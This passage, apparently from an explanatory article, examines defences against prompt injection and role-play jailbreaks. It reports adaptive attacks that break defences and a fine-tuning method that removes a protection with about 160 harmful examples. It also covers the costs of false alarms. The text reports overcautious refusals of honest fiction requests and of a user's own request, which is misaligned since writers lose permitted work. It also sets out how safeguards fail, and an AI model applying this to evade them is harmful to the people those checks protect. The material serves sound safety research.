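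A filter that reads only the reply also lacks information it may need to judge it. A threatening letter in a play can contain the same words as one that somebody intends to send. Gupta and Tanwisuth, whose judge saw only the replies, acknowledge that some can't be assessed without the original request. Giving the filter the whole conversation would supply that context, but it would also let the attacker's framing influence the filter.

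### Attackers who adapt

Ye and colleagues report, from work by Nasr and colleagues (2025), that attackers who adapt to a defence have broken many published defences. Later defences are still much weaker against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. When Chen and colleagues searched for the string of characters that worked best against a particular model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama defended by Meta-SecAlign obeyed the planted instruction in 47.1% of tests, compared with 0.5% for fixed attacks on the same benchmark. The undefended model obeyed in 98.1%. The search needs access to the model's weights, which a museum visitor would not have if a company hosted the model.

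Chen and colleagues also cite a newer image-based attack that succeeds against their defended Qwen3.6-27B without such access. GPT-6 Astra did far better in OpenAI's own tests, resisting nearly all indirect attacks from a model trained to attack other models. That result covers only one attacker, and OpenAI does not say how much each defence contributed to the improvement.

Coupling's developers did not test it against attacks designed to defeat it. They found that someone who can retrain the model can undo the protection with about 160 harmful examples, which matters mainly for models with publicly downloadable weights.

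### The unequal cost of false alarms

How cautious a defence should be depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a request is an attack, *M* the cost of missing an attack and *F* the cost of refusing an honest request. Refusing makes sense when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

For an override command on a web page, *p* is high and *F* is low. Few pages have a legitimate reason to tell a chatbot to ignore its instructions, and a chatbot that disregards the command can still summarise the rest of the page. Even when a page is about prompt injection, the chatbot usually only has to read, quote or translate the commands, not obey them. When asked to rewrite commands without carrying them out, Llama with Meta-SecAlign's defence did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model. The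 loss becomes serious when a model mistakes the user's own request for an attack, as the SecAlign agent did.

Most requests for a villain's speech are honest, and refusing one denies the writer the whole speech. Suppose one request in 1,000 (0.1%) is an attack. If missing an attack were 100 times as bad as refusing an honest writer, refusing would make sense only when the chance of an attack was above about 1%. The model should then write the speech unless something in the request makes an attack at least ten times as likely. If missing an attack were 10,000 times as bad, the threshold would fall to about 0.01%, and refusing every such request would be reasonable. A developer might therefore accept many false alarms on requests involving weapons but very few on requests for a treasure hunt.

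Few studies have measured those false alarms for fiction. The clearest evidence comes from Chowdhury and colleagues, whose edits to restore refusal under role-play also made Llama and Gemma refuse many more harmless requests. They wrote the harmless requests themselves, without an independent check, and later found that one was still harmful and another garbled. Excluding the two pairs that contained these requests changed no measured effect by more than 0.81 points.

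XSTest gives a rough range of false-alarm rates for trained defences, although its questions are not requests for fiction. Out of 999 honest writers and one attacker, a model with coupling's 3.5% rate would turn away about 35 of the writers, and one with RepBend's 87.8% rate would turn away about 877. Ordinary fiction probably looks less alarming than XSTest's questions, so the real numbers could be lower, but neither method's developers have measured them.

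Safety training may also weaken role-play in ways that refusal rates miss. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Too Good to be Bad* that it conflicts with playing morally ambiguous or villainous characters convincingly, and they built a benchmark to test this. A model can accept a request for a villain and then write one who is never really villainous. A test such as XSTest would count that as a helpful reply, even though the writer couldn't use the character as a villain.
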